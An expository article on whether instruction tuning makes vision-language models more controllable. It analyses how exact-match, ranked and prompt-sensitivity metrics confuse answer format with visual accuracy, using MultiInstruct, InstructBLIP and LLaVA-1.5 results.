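# Does instruction tuning make vision-language models more controllable, and how is that measured?

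## What instruction tuning is and what controllability means

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph and ask for a caption, a count of the people in it or a translation of a road sign. Most such models go through instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks written as instructions, each with a target response. When the tasks include images, researchers call this visual instruction tuning. Researchers often credit it with making models more controllable, meaning better at doing what the user asked in the way the user asked. That is hard to establish because many benchmarks combine in one score whether the model read the image correctly and whether it put the answer in the expected form.

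### The parts of the model and what training changes

A vision-language model usually has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each small patch of the picture. A connector converts those vectors into the kind that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the user's text as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

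*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical vision-language model. Its encoder works on patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and a small two-layer network merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token for the language model. An image of 448 by 448 pixels therefore yields 1,024 patches and 256 visual tokens. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL models have the same three parts, and *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the patch vectors enter the language model's context like the vectors of any other tokens.

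Developers usually start from an existing encoder and language model and train the combination in stages. Many still follow the recipe from LLaVA, an early open model. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from an image encoder called CLIP, a language model called Vicuna and a single matrix connecting them. They first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 captioned images, so that the image vectors fit the language model's vocabulary. In the instruction-tuning stage, they trained the matrix and the language model together and kept the encoder fixed. *Byte Language Models* (2026) still reports the same two stages with the same parts fixed, but with a two-layer connector.

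But practice varies. In *Vision-Language Instruction Tuning*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2023) reviewed several dozen models and found that some developers trained only the connector and left the language model unchanged, while a few trained everything. This choice matters for control because, if the encoder stays fixed, instruction tuning can improve how the connector and language model use what the encoder extracts from the image, and how the answer is expressed, but not the extraction itself.

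Many developers add another training stage after instruction tuning. Preference optimisation trains the model to assign higher probability to responses that people (or another model) preferred than to those they rejected. It sometimes uses a separate reward model that imitates human preferences. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) contrasts this approach with instruction tuning, which needs a written target for every item. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has the model produce its own responses and reinforces those that pass an automatic test, such as a word count or a match with a known answer. This reinforcement stage can be much smaller than supervised tuning. The model in *LoopVL* (2026) used 6 million tokens for reinforcement and 16.81 billion for supervised tuning.

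### From a labelled image to an instruction

Suppose a dataset for visual question answering contains a photograph of a bus, the question "What colour is the bus?" and the label "red". A conventional classifier would treat "red" as one entry in a fixed list of answers. To turn the item into instruction data, a developer inserts the question into the gap in a template, producing "Look at the image and answer the question. What colour is the bus?" The developer may also add a format instruction, such as "Answer with one word." The model receives the photograph as visual tokens alongside this text. The label "red" becomes the target response, followed by a stop marker to show where the response ends.

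During training the model sees the whole sequence, but the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, covers only the response. *V-GIFT* (2026) writes the standard form as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x, I)$$

where $I$ is the image, $x$ the instruction, $y_1$ to $y_M$ the tokens of the response and $\theta$ the weights that training may change. The visual tokens and the words of the instruction influence the prediction, but the model gets no credit or penalty for predicting them. In LLaVA the loss also took in the stop marker, so the model learned where to end an answer as well as what to put in it.

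For the bus, the loss covers two tokens, "red" and the stop marker (if "red" is a single token). Suppose that before tuning, the model would have written "The bus is red." It has the colour right, but it gives "red" a probability of only 0.05 as the first word, and the stop marker a probability of 0.3 after it. The loss is −ln 0.05 − ln 0.3, or about 4.2, all of it due to the form of the answer. A model that misidentified the bus as blue could have just as large a loss. Training on one-word labels therefore affects both the form and the content of answers, and the size of the loss does not show which was wrong.

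People who build these datasets have long worried that short labels will make a model overfit to terse replies. Li and colleagues describe two remedies. Some developers have a language model expand the label into a fuller answer, while others keep the label and add a request for brevity to the instruction. Only the second remedy gives the model a cue in its input for when to answer briefly and when to answer at length.

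One of the two main ways to create instruction data is to put examples from existing datasets into templates. This takes little work, and people have usually checked the labels. *InstructBLIP* (2023), for instance, used 10 to 15 templates per task. Labels can also be produced without human annotators. *V-GIFT* rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, asks for the angle, and uses the number of degrees as the target response.

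The other source is a stronger model that writes the responses. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues used a text-only version of GPT-4. They gave it captions of an image, a list of the objects in it with their bounding-box coordinates, and a few hand-written examples, and had it write as though it could see the image. This produced 158,000 items: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that call for reasoning. The responses are longer and more varied than dataset labels, but GPT-4 never saw the images, so it could only guess at anything the captions and boxes left out. Li and colleagues warn that data of this kind can contain hallucinations, or details with no basis in the image.

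Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge model, a language model that grades another model's responses. LLaVA scored 85.1% relative to GPT-4 on their synthetic test set. This score is weak evidence about control because a single overall grade can reflect accuracy, fluency or how well the response follows instructions.

### Who says that it improves control

*Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a survey mainly of text models, makes the most explicit claim that instruction tuning improves controllability. It lists "more controllable and predictable model behavior" among three benefits of instruction tuning. It argues that instructions constrain the output to the characteristics or domain knowledge the user wants, which gives people a way to intervene in what the model does. This claim appears in the survey's introduction and is not an experimental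 result. *CodeLSI* (2025), a paper on generating computer code, repeats it as background in nearly the same words and does not test it.

In *Visual Instruction Tuning towards General-Purpose Multimodal Model* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), control means choosing the task, whereas Zhang and colleagues are at least as concerned with the character of the response. Older vision systems had the task built into their architecture, so a segmentation system could return only a mask of fixed dimensions. With instruction tuning, the user can ask the same model to describe an image or to locate the objects in it. Huang and colleagues speak of arbitrary instructions, and the natural way to test whether a model can follow them is with a held-out task, a kind of task that researchers keep out of training and use only for testing.

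Zhang and colleagues also report a criticism that instruction tuning teaches surface patterns, such as the output format, rather than the task itself. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) makes the milder claim that tuning mostly refines how a model communicates and adds little knowledge. The criticism is compatible with the claim that instruction tuning makes models more controllable. A model that has learned only when to answer in one word and when to answer in a paragraph is more controllable in one useful respect, even if its visual perception has not improved.

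Instruction tuning may also affect how well a model sees. *V-GIFT* added rotation puzzles and similar items to the ordinary instruction data, at 3 to 10% of its size, and scores on visual perception tests rose in almost all settings. All the models compared had also been trained on the ordinary data, so better adherence to the answer format seems unlikely to explain the whole gain.

### Controllability, compliance and correctness

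Controllability is the degree to which changing the instruction changes the response as requested and leaves the rest of the response unchanged. If a model answers every question with one word, it satisfies users who ask for one word, but they can't control the length of its answers, because asking for a paragraph changes nothing. If a model shortens its answer on request but also names a different colour, it has changed something the user wanted to keep.

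Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured both halves for language models that rewrite text. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, then compared the change the user requested with the change the model made. For example, a user might want to raise a text's difficulty from 0.3 to 0.7 and keep its length at 0.5. If the rewrite scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.8 for length, the model has fallen short by a quarter of the requested change, which they call miscalibration, and has lengthened the text unasked, which is a side effect. They measure side effects as the unrequested movement divided by the total movement, here 0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.71. This example is invented, but its side-effect score is close to the median of 0.718 for Llama-3.3-70B, which had the lowest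 side effects of the Llama models they tested. Reinforcement learning with the measured error as a penalty improved a smaller model, though side effects remained.

In *Grounding on Request*, Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructions control which source a vision-language model's answer follows. In their example, a picture shows a purple frog and its caption calls the frog green. Told to go by the image, the model answers "purple". The researchers then recolour the frog orange to see whether the answer changes to match, and separately change only the caption to see whether the answer stays the same. When told to use the image, Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, gave the right answer on 33.6% of items from one benchmark, but it was right both before and after the image changed on only 15.0%. In nine of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, at least a quarter of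 the initially correct answers failed to follow the edited image. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to a fixed list of answers, so the layout of a written response could not affect the result. A correct answer can therefore be poor evidence of control even when format plays no part.

Most tests of instruction following evaluate single responses, not how responses change when the instruction changes, so two narrower terms are useful for them. Compliance is whether a response meets the instruction's requirements for what it must contain or how it must look, whether or not its content is true. Correctness is whether the content is true of the image and answers the question, whatever its form. In the red bus example, with the instruction to answer in one word, a response can be compliant or not and correct or not, which gives four possible outcomes.

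| Outcome | Example response | Strict scoring | Lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and compliant | "Red" | credit | credit |
| Correct only | "The bus in the photo is red." | no credit | credit |
| Compliant only | "Blue" | no credit | no credit |
| Neither | "The bus in the photo is blue." | no credit | no credit |

Strict scoring gives credit only when the response is both correct and in the expected form. The usual example is exact match, which compares the response with the reference answer character by character. Lenient scoring uses a rule or a judge model to extract the answer from the response, whatever its form, and checks only the content. The extraction can go wrong. For example, a rule that looks for the word "red" would give credit to "The bus is not red."

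### How a score can rise without better vision

A model might answer 80% of questions correctly both before and after instruction tuning, but comply with the one-word format 50% of the time before tuning and 90% after. If correctness and compliance are independent, its exact-match score rises from 40% (0.8 × 0.5) to 72% (0.8 × 0.9), even though its visual ability has not changed. Lenient scoring, which extracts the answer from a longer response, would give 80% both times if the extraction works.

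A model that complied 90% of the time throughout, and whose correctness rose from about 44% to 80%, would also go from 40% to 72% on exact match, but its whole gain would be visual. We therefore cannot distinguish these models by exact match alone.

Correctness and format compliance may well not be independent in real responses. A model might ramble when the image is hard to make out, so that its wrong answers are also the badly formatted ones. If 80% of responses are correct and 50% follow the required format, between 30% and 50% do both, and raising compliance to 90% moves that range to between 70% and 80%. With accuracy unchanged, the exact-match score therefore rises by at least 20 points.

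## MultiInstruct: does the wording of the instruction matter?

When instruction tuning raises a model's score on a held-out task, the improvement may come from the instructions or simply from training on many labelled images. Xu, Shen and Huang (2022), in *MULTIINSTRUCT*, built the first instruction-tuning dataset for tasks that combine images and text, and included a control in their experiment that helps separate these explanations. They also measured how much a model's scores changed when the same request was worded differently.

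### The dataset and the task-name control

MultiInstruct contains 62 tasks from 21 existing datasets. Of these, 34 are existing tasks and the other 28 are derived from them. For example, in one existing task the model finds the region of an image that matches a caption, and in a derived version it picks that region from a list. Two experts wrote five instructions for each task and checked each other's work.

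The model was OFA, which has 472 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. It can output locations as well as words, marking a region with four location tokens that each give a coordinate on a scale of 1,000 steps. Xu and colleagues trained OFA on 53 tasks, choosing one of each task's five instructions at random for each item, and held out the other nine tasks. They tested it on each held-out task five times, once with each of the task's instructions.

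As a control, MultiInstruct trained OFA on the same items but replaced each instruction with the task's name. An item might begin with "Grounded VQA;" (VQA stands for visual question answering) instead of asking "Which region is the answer to" the question that follows. The images, target responses and any answer options stayed the same, so a difference in scores should come from the instructions. InstructBLIP's developers later made a similar comparison with multitask training.

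A task name such as "Visual Text Extraction" is still a kind of instruction, because it tells a reader roughly what to do. The control therefore compares a full sentence with a short label, which is a harder test for instructions than a comparison with no description.

### Where full instructions helped

The table gives average scores across the five wordings, with the standard deviation in brackets. The model trained on task names has only one score per task, because each task has only one name. Tasks with an asterisk use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the response in the same order. The others use accuracy.

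| Held-out task | Untuned OFA | Tuned with task names | Tuned with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded VQA | 0.00 (0.01) | 0.00 | 47.22 (23.08) |
| Visual Text Extraction* | 17.62 (16.82) | 36.30 | 62.43 (11.56) |
| Visual Dialogue* | 28.71 (9.81) | 25.18 | 32.91 (7.59) |
| Text VQA* | 9.30 (5.42) | 23.80 | 26.46 (0.83) |
| Commonsense VQA* | 14.97 (4.30) | 48.99 | 50.60 (1.12) |
| NLVR (reasoning about shapes) | 52.10 (3.35) | 55.35 | 56.18 (0.95) |
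| Visual Spatial Reasoning | 35.29 (22.21) | 53.76 | 53.90 (1.38) |
| Visual Entailment | 41.86 (10.99) | 55.70 | 55.06 (0.76) |
| Disaster Type Classification | 9.64 (4.34) | 62.65 | 56.00 (12.96) |

Xu and colleagues report that instructions beat task names on every held-out task, and conclude that the improvement comes mainly from the instructions rather than from training on many tasks. But the first claim holds only if we compare the best of the five wordings with the single score for task names. If we average the five wordings instead, task names did slightly better on Visual Entailment and clearly better on Disaster Type Classification. The two methods were less than a point apart on Visual Spatial Reasoning and NLVR, and since the researchers trained each model only once, differences this small may be due to chance.

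The conclusion about the source of the improvement is also too broad. Across the nine tasks, training with instructions scored an average of 8.8 points higher than training with task names, but 93% of that difference came from Grounded VQA and Visual Text Extraction. On six of the nine tasks, training with task names produced about four fifths or more of the improvement over untuned OFA.

The rest of the input may explain part of this pattern. In Visual Text Extraction, the model has to copy out the words in a picture, and a model that doesn't know this could reasonably describe the picture instead. In Visual Entailment and Disaster Type Classification, the input lists the possible answers, so a sentence explaining the task adds less. Grounded VQA doesn't fit this explanation, because full instructions made the largest difference there even though its input lists the candidate regions.

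With its best wording, untuned OFA scored 54.99 on Visual Spatial Reasoning and 56.06 on NLVR, about the same as the instruction-tuned model's averages. Visual Spatial Reasoning is a true-or-false task, so random guessing would score 50%. Untuned OFA's average of 35.29 therefore suggests that under some wordings it often wrote neither "true" nor "false". Tuning made the bad wordings work about as well as the good ones, which is a useful gain in control, but there is little sign here that the model became better at judging where things are.

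### Why the untuned model scored zero

In grounded VQA, the answer to each question is a region of the image. Xu and colleagues scored a response by comparing the region the model wrote with each region on a list of options. They measured overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and took the option with the greatest overlap as the model's choice. A response that overlapped none of the options counted as wrong.

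This method doesn't require exact coordinates, but it does require the model to answer in region tokens. If the question is what a man is holding and the correct region contains an umbrella, a model that writes "an umbrella" gets no credit, even though it has understood the picture. When the researchers read untuned OFA's responses, they found that it had failed to produce region tokens. Its score of zero is therefore almost no evidence of whether it could find the right part of the image.

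So at least part of the rise from 0.00 to 47.22 came from the model learning to answer with a region. We can't tell how much, because the paper does not report how many of the tuned model's responses contained one. If 60% did, for example, the model chose correctly in nearly 80% of those responses.

The model given task names scored zero even though it had also trained on tasks with regions as answers, so it had practice in writing them. It probably failed for the same reason as untuned OFA. If so, it could write regions but did not recognise from an unfamiliar task name and a list of candidate regions that it should, and an instruction containing the word "region" gave it that cue. This would be good evidence that instructions can control the form of an answer on a new task, though not reliably. The best wording scored 64.32, but the standard deviation was 23.08, so at least one of the others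 must have scored far lower.

Instruction tuning on text alone did not transfer to images. After training on 832 text-only tasks, OFA still scored 0.00 on Grounded VQA, and its average score on Visual Entailment fell from 41.86 to 14.86. The researchers found that the model now used the image less when processing the words in its input, which may explain the decline. Mixing the text tasks with the visual ones worked much better, raising Disaster Type Classification from 56.00 to 64.31 and cutting the standard deviation across instruction wordings from 12.96 to 2.39.

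### Measuring sensitivity to wording

Xu and colleagues proposed a metric called Sensitivity to summarise how much scores depend on wording. For a set of tasks $T$, it is

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{\sigma_t}{\mu_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the mean of the model's scores on task $t$ across the five wordings and $\sigma_t$ is their standard deviation. Lower is better. When they trained OFA with five instructions per task instead of one, Sensitivity fell from 24.62 to 10.45 (as percentages), and the average score rose from 42.81 to 47.82. The second Sensitivity figure is hard to reproduce. Putting the published results for the nine tasks into the formula gives about 13.8, and the paper does not explain the difference. Even 13.8 would be a large improvement on 24.62.

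Dividing by the mean causes a problem, because a model can improve its Sensitivity, where lower is better, just by scoring higher. On Commonsense VQA, instruction tuning reduced the ratio of standard deviation to mean from 0.29 (4.30/14.97) to 0.02 (1.12/50.60). The standard deviation did shrink, but the higher mean alone would have reduced the ratio to 0.08. On Disaster Type Classification, the standard deviation tripled, from 4.34 to 12.96, so scores varied more across wordings after tuning. Sensitivity still improved, from 0.45 to 0.23, because the mean rose nearly sixfold.

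A model that ignores its instructions would get a perfect Sensitivity of zero. For example, if it replied "true" to everything, its score would be the same under all five wordings. Low Sensitivity is therefore a good sign only if we also know that the model's response changes when the request does.

Sensitivity also uses average scores, so it can miss changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers only the first six of ten questions correctly with one wording, and only the last six with another. Both wordings score 60%, so Sensitivity is zero, even though eight of the ten answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

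### The objection that models learn only the format

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested the criticism that instruction tuning teaches mainly surface patterns. They used a text-only model with 770 million parameters and more than 800 tasks. Each prompt contained a definition of the task and two worked examples. In a simplified version, they reduced the definition to a list of permitted labels for classification tasks and removed it for most others. Models trained and tested on the simplified prompts did almost as well as those with the full definitions.

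They also compared tuning with random guessing. Training on one item from each task raised the model's exact-match score on held-out classification tasks from 12.78% to 43%, about the same as the 42.6% scored by picking a permitted label at random. The share of responses that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%, so learning to reply with a label could account for the whole gain. Training on 200 items per task raised the score to 52%, so the model could learn more than the format.

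Kung and Peng then showed how format can distort a comparison between models. Under strict scoring, T0, another instruction-tuned model, came last on the classification tasks with 34.03%, which is worse than guessing. Only about 65% of its responses were permitted labels. When the researchers restricted the models' output to those labels, T0 rose to 51.31% and overtook a rival model, which improved only from 44.29% to 47.12%.

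This objection fits the MultiInstruct results on Visual Entailment and Disaster Type Classification, where task names did at least as well as full instructions. It fits Visual Text Extraction less well, since instructions added 26 points there. One likely reason is that Kung and Peng kept two worked examples in the prompt, which show the model what kind of answer to give even without a definition. Xu and colleagues gave no examples, so their model had to rely more on the instructions.

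Other results limit this objection. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) ran similar tests at about the same time. Compared with no definition, a full definition raised the score of a 770-million-parameter model by 4.0 points and that of a related 3-billion-parameter model by 9.4, so larger models may make more use of what an instruction contains. But the information seems to matter more than the prose, since the larger model did about as well with a short form giving the task's category, subject area, type of reasoning and labels as it did with full sentences (53.21 against 53.63).

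Kung and Peng found a stronger effect in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a wide variety of instructions. Alpaca was evidently using the definitions, because its score on tasks that require free text fell from 44.40 to 34.80 when the definitions were simplified. Its classification score fell by only 3.4 points.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that a language model can learn to follow instructions from training on responses alone. The model may already have learned from ordinary text which responses go with which requests, and tuning may mainly bring that knowledge out. If so, the finished model may still use full instructions even though simplified ones were good enough for training. Kung and Peng acknowledge that the models may have had some understanding of instructions before tuning, but they did not study this.

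### How much wording still matters

Later work supports the idea that training on varied wordings makes vision-language models less sensitive to phrasing. In *Investigating the Scaling Effect of Instruction Templates for Training Multimodal Language Model*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5 on its usual 665,000 items but varied the number of instruction wordings from 10 to 15,000. With 5,000 wordings, the 7-billion-parameter version's average score rose from 48.94% to 54.18%, and the gap between its best and worst wordings shrank from 13.93 points to 8.84. Unlike Sensitivity, this gap does not shrink automatically when the average rises. The scoring accepted an option's letter or its text and otherwise matched the response to the option closest in meaning, so better formatting probably explains little of the gain.

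But more variety was not always better. The 13-billion-parameter version did best with only 100 wordings, and gained just 1.1 points. Wang and colleagues also chose the number of wordings using the same benchmarks as the final comparison, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too large.

How much the wording appears to matter depends heavily on the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran text-only tests of Gemma-2, a small Google model, with 12 prompts. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across the prompts when they scored it by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, but only half a point when a judge model read its responses. Much of the apparent sensitivity therefore came from the scoring method. Individual answers were less stable than the half-point figure suggests, though. When people checked a sample of responses from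 two models, they found that for 27% of questions at least one of the 12 prompts changed whether the answer was correct.

Vision-language models show the same pattern. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. A metric based on average scores, such as Sensitivity, would not detect these changes, which are a serious problem for a doctor who needs the same diagnosis however the question is worded.

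A model can answer an identical prompt differently each time, so not every changed answer is due to wording. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) checked for this with GPT-5.5. Three altered prompts produced the same answers as the original for 82.5% to 91.7% of video clips, and repeating the original prompt produced the same answers for 88.9% and 90.0%. For this model, changing the prompt made little difference beyond ordinary randomness, although with 120 clips per task the study could have missed an effect of a few points. Any study that counts changed answers needs to repeat the original prompt as a baseline.

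Some models are also more sensitive to wording than others, and some phrasings cause more trouble. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested eight ways of asking for an object's colour. On average, the three main models gave the same answer as they did to the plainest wording 93.9% of the time, but InternVL-26B did so only 80% of the time. Its answers matched the image 55% to 57% of the time for "Can you tell me the color" and "Describe the color", compared with more than 76% for the other wordings. Both phrases invite a longer reply, so the form of the answer may again be part of the problem.

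Some evidence suggests that changing the answer format affects a model's internal processing more than rewording the question does. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced a model's internal vectors for the words of a prompt and checked whether its answer followed the replacements or the untouched vectors for the image. On questions about where objects were in artificial images, the answer followed the replacements 98% of the time with the original wording and 97% with a reworded question. For recognising objects, however, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended answers changed which set of vectors the model relied on.

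Sensitivity to wording can be a sign that a model is following instructions. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tested 61 prompts on 10 vision-language models and found that minor changes to a prompt could shift accuracy by up to 15%. The two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were more sensitive than the open ones, which the researchers attribute to closer attention to instructions. When a prompt told the models to act as a careless student who overlooks details and makes mistakes, the proprietary models' accuracy fell by about half, which is arguably what the prompt asked for. A model that ignored the role would have kept its accuracy and looked more robust.

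A fair test of wording therefore has to keep the request the same, and it should be paired with a test that changes the request. Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on 22 vision-language models in *PARC*, using a consistency score where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they reworded questions without changing the correct answer, the models averaged between 0.63 and 0.78. When they changed the meaning so that the answer should change too, for example by asking which animal has shorter fur instead of longer fur, the models averaged between 0.09 and 0.35. On a question with two options, a score of 0.09 means that the model changed its answer about 55% of the time, when it should have changed it every time.

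## InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5: learning when to answer briefly

Training on short answers can make a model terse. To prevent this, two open models from 2023, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, were trained with instructions that indicate when to be brief. Both models are now outdated, but researchers still use LLaVA-1.5's format instructions. The original experiments on both models also show how easily a change in answer style can be mistaken for better vision.

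### InstructBLIP's templates

InstructBLIP, developed mainly at Salesforce Research, builds on BLIP-2, an earlier model trained on captioned images. Its developers converted 26 public datasets in 11 task categories into instructions, then trained on 13 of the datasets and tested on the other 13. They left four categories out of training entirely: visual reasoning, questions about videos, dialogue about an image and image classification.

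InstructBLIP chooses at random among 10 to 15 instruction templates for each task. For datasets with short answers, it adds words such as "short" or "briefly" to some of the templates, as in "Briefly describe the content of the image," to reduce the risk of the model overfitting to short outputs.

But many short answers were paired with prompts that didn't ask for brevity. Four of the captioning templates, including "Write a description for the photo", don't mention length, though their target responses were the same short captions. One visual question answering template contained only the question. From these examples, the model learns to answer briefly by default.

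### Using the instruction to select visual information

InstructBLIP also uses the instruction earlier, when it extracts information from the image. Its connector, a small network called a Q-Former, uses a fixed number of learned query vectors to gather information from the image encoder's output. This is the only visual information the language model receives. In BLIP-2, the Q-Former doesn't receive the instruction, so the language model gets the same visual vectors whatever the user asks. InstructBLIP gives the instruction to the Q-Former as well, so it can gather different details when the user asks about the colour of a bus than when they ask about the number on the front.

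To test this, the developers trained a version whose Q-Former did not receive the instruction. With FlanT5-XL as the language model, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 63.4% on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with images, and from 48.4% to 45.9% on GQA, which asks about everyday scenes. On ScienceQA the model chose from a fixed list of answers, so badly formatted responses can't have caused the drop there. This is fairly good evidence that the instruction helped the model extract more useful visual information.

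The evidence is less clear for the version built on Vicuna-7B. Its largest drop, from 52.2% to 36.8%, was on iVQA, a set of video questions that the model answered in its own words. The developers trained only the Q-Former during instruction tuning, not the encoder or language model, so anything the model learned about answer length had to reach the language model through the Q-Former's vectors. A Q-Former that doesn't receive the instruction can't adjust those vectors to the request, so part of the 15.4-point drop may reflect the form of the answers. The model lost only 5.3 points on ScienceQA and 1.9 on IconQA, a set of questions about abstract diagrams. On both, it chose its answers from a list.

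### Instructions against multitask training

*InstructBLIP* also compares instruction tuning with multitask training on the same datasets. One multitask model trained on the original inputs and answers without instructions. Another trained with a label such as "[Visual question answering:VQAv2]" before each input, much like the task-name control in MultiInstruct. All the methods did about equally well on the datasets used in training, but instruction tuning did much better on held-out datasets, where multitask training did no better than the original BLIP-2.

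The developers conclude that instructions are the key to generalisation. This result favours instructions more than MultiInstruct's, where task names alone produced most of the improvement on most tasks. But the held-out score is an average over eight datasets, and the model wrote its own answers on only about half of them, so we can't tell from the average how much of the advantage came from giving answers in the right form.

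### Ranked answers and free answers

InstructBLIP's two scoring methods provide a rough natural experiment. For most datasets the model wrote an answer, and the developers compared it with the reference. For classification and multiple-choice tasks, and for two sets of video questions, they had the model rank a fixed list $C$ of candidate answers. The prediction was the candidate with the highest log-likelihood:

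$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \sum_{j} \log p_\theta(c_j \mid c_{<j}, x, I)$$

Here $c_j$ is the $j$-th token of candidate $c$, and the other symbols are defined as in the training loss. A model that would have written "The bus is red" can still get credit if it gives "red" a higher probability than "blue". Ranking therefore rules out errors where the model writes something that isn't a valid answer.

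The table compares BLIP-2 with InstructBLIP on the held-out question-answering sets that are scored by accuracy and clearly belong to one group or the other. The last column gives the gain for the FlanT5-XL version.

| Test set | Scoring | BLIP-2, Vicuna-7B | InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B | Gain | Gain with FlanT5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | Free | 38.6 | 49.2 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| TextVQA | Free | 40.1 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
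| VizWiz | Free | 25.3 | 34.5 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| iVQA (video) | Free | 27.5 | 52.2 | 24.7 | 12.7 |
| IconQA | Ranked | 39.7 | 43.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| ScienceQA | Ranked | 53.8 | 60.5 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| MSVD-QA (video) | Ranked | 18.3 | 41.8 | 23.5 | 9.7 |
| MSRVTT-QA (video) | Ranked | 9.2 | 22.1 | 12.9 | 8.8 |

For Vicuna-7B, the average gain on the image tests was about 10 points with free answers and 5 with ranking. We would expect a larger gain with free answers if some of it came from learning to answer briefly. The prompts for the free-answer tests ended with "Short answer:", and InstructBLIP had trained on similar cues, so it was probably better at following them.

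The video results show that this can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy on MSVD-QA more than doubled even though the model only had to rank candidate answers, so invalid answers cannot account for the gain. InstructBLIP had never trained on video (it received four frames from each clip), so this is a substantial improvement on a new kind of task.

FlanT5-XL shows the opposite pattern on images, gaining an average of 3.6 points for free answers and 10 for ranked ones. The language models' earlier training may explain the difference. FlanT5 was trained mainly on text benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice or classification tasks, whereas Vicuna was trained on open-ended instructions and so had more to learn about giving short answers.

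Ranking doesn't remove every effect of answer style, however. Suppose a video shows one man cooking, the question is who is cooking, and the candidates include "man" and "two". A model that tends to answer in full sentences might be likely to write "A man is cooking." It gives both candidates a tiny probability as the first word, but "two" may rank higher because more sentences start with it. Training on short answers would correct the ranking without improving the model's vision. This may be one reason why Vicuna scored far below FlanT5-XL on MSVD-QA before tuning (18.3% against 33.7%) with the same image encoder, and almost matched it afterward (41.8% against 43.4%).

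The gains on questions scored by ranking therefore show that instruction tuning did more than reduce the number of invalid answers, but they do not prove that it improved the model's visual perception. We also cannot find the effect of format by subtracting these gains from those on freely answered questions, because the two groups contain different questions. Finding it would require scoring the same questions both ways.

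### Why ambiguous prompts lead to short answers

The original LLaVA had the opposite problem to InstructBLIP. Its training data, written by GPT-4, lacked short-answer questions, so the model did badly on benchmarks that require one-word answers and tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions. Its developers wanted to add short-answer data without making all of the model's answers terse.

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, illustrates the risk with a picture of a man ironing clothes on the back of a moving car. When asked whether this was unusual and told to explain in detail, InstructBLIP answered only "yes". The InstructBLIP paper gives a more favourable example, in which the model names the painter of the Mona Lisa in three words while LLaVA writes a paragraph. A short answer is fine there, but the ironing example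 is a clear failure of control because the request for detail had no effect.

Liu and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is ambiguous prompts, such as "Q: [question] A:", which don't indicate how long the answer should be. The second is that InstructBLIP's developers did not train the language model. This left the Q-Former to control answer length through its visual vectors, and it may be too small to do that well.

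A simplified example shows how ambiguity could make a model answer briefly every time. LLaVA-1.5's training data contains 244,000 items with an instruction to answer in a single word or phrase, and 158,000 items from the original LLaVA data, most of which need longer answers. Suppose we delete those instructions and nothing else distinguishes the two groups. About 61% of answers are then short (244 out of 402), so after writing "yes" the model learns to give the stop marker a probability of about 0.61. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the model stops there every time, even though about 39% of the training answers were longer. Real questions contain other clues about length, but the ironing example suggests that a model may not give them enough weight.

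### The format instruction and its effect

Liu and colleagues fixed this by ending each short-answer question with "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" and each multiple-choice question with "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly." Of the 665,000 items in the final training set, only the 158,000 from the original LLaVA and 40,000 text-only conversations had no format instruction. They also trained the language model along with the connector.

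The LLaVA-1.5 paper adds its changes one at a time and reports results on three benchmarks. GQA requires short answers, MME consists of yes-or-no questions about images, and MM-Vet tests open-ended conversation, scored by GPT-4.

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | GQA | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | not reported | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| With short-answer data (VQAv2) added | 47.0 | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
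| With the format instruction added as well | 46.8 | 1323.8 | 26.3 |

The format instruction raised the MME score by 126.8 points, or about 11%, and left GQA almost unchanged. The MME gain seems more likely to come from the model answering with a plain "yes" or "no" than from better visual recognition, which we would expect to improve GQA too. However, Liu and colleagues don't report how many responses had the right form.

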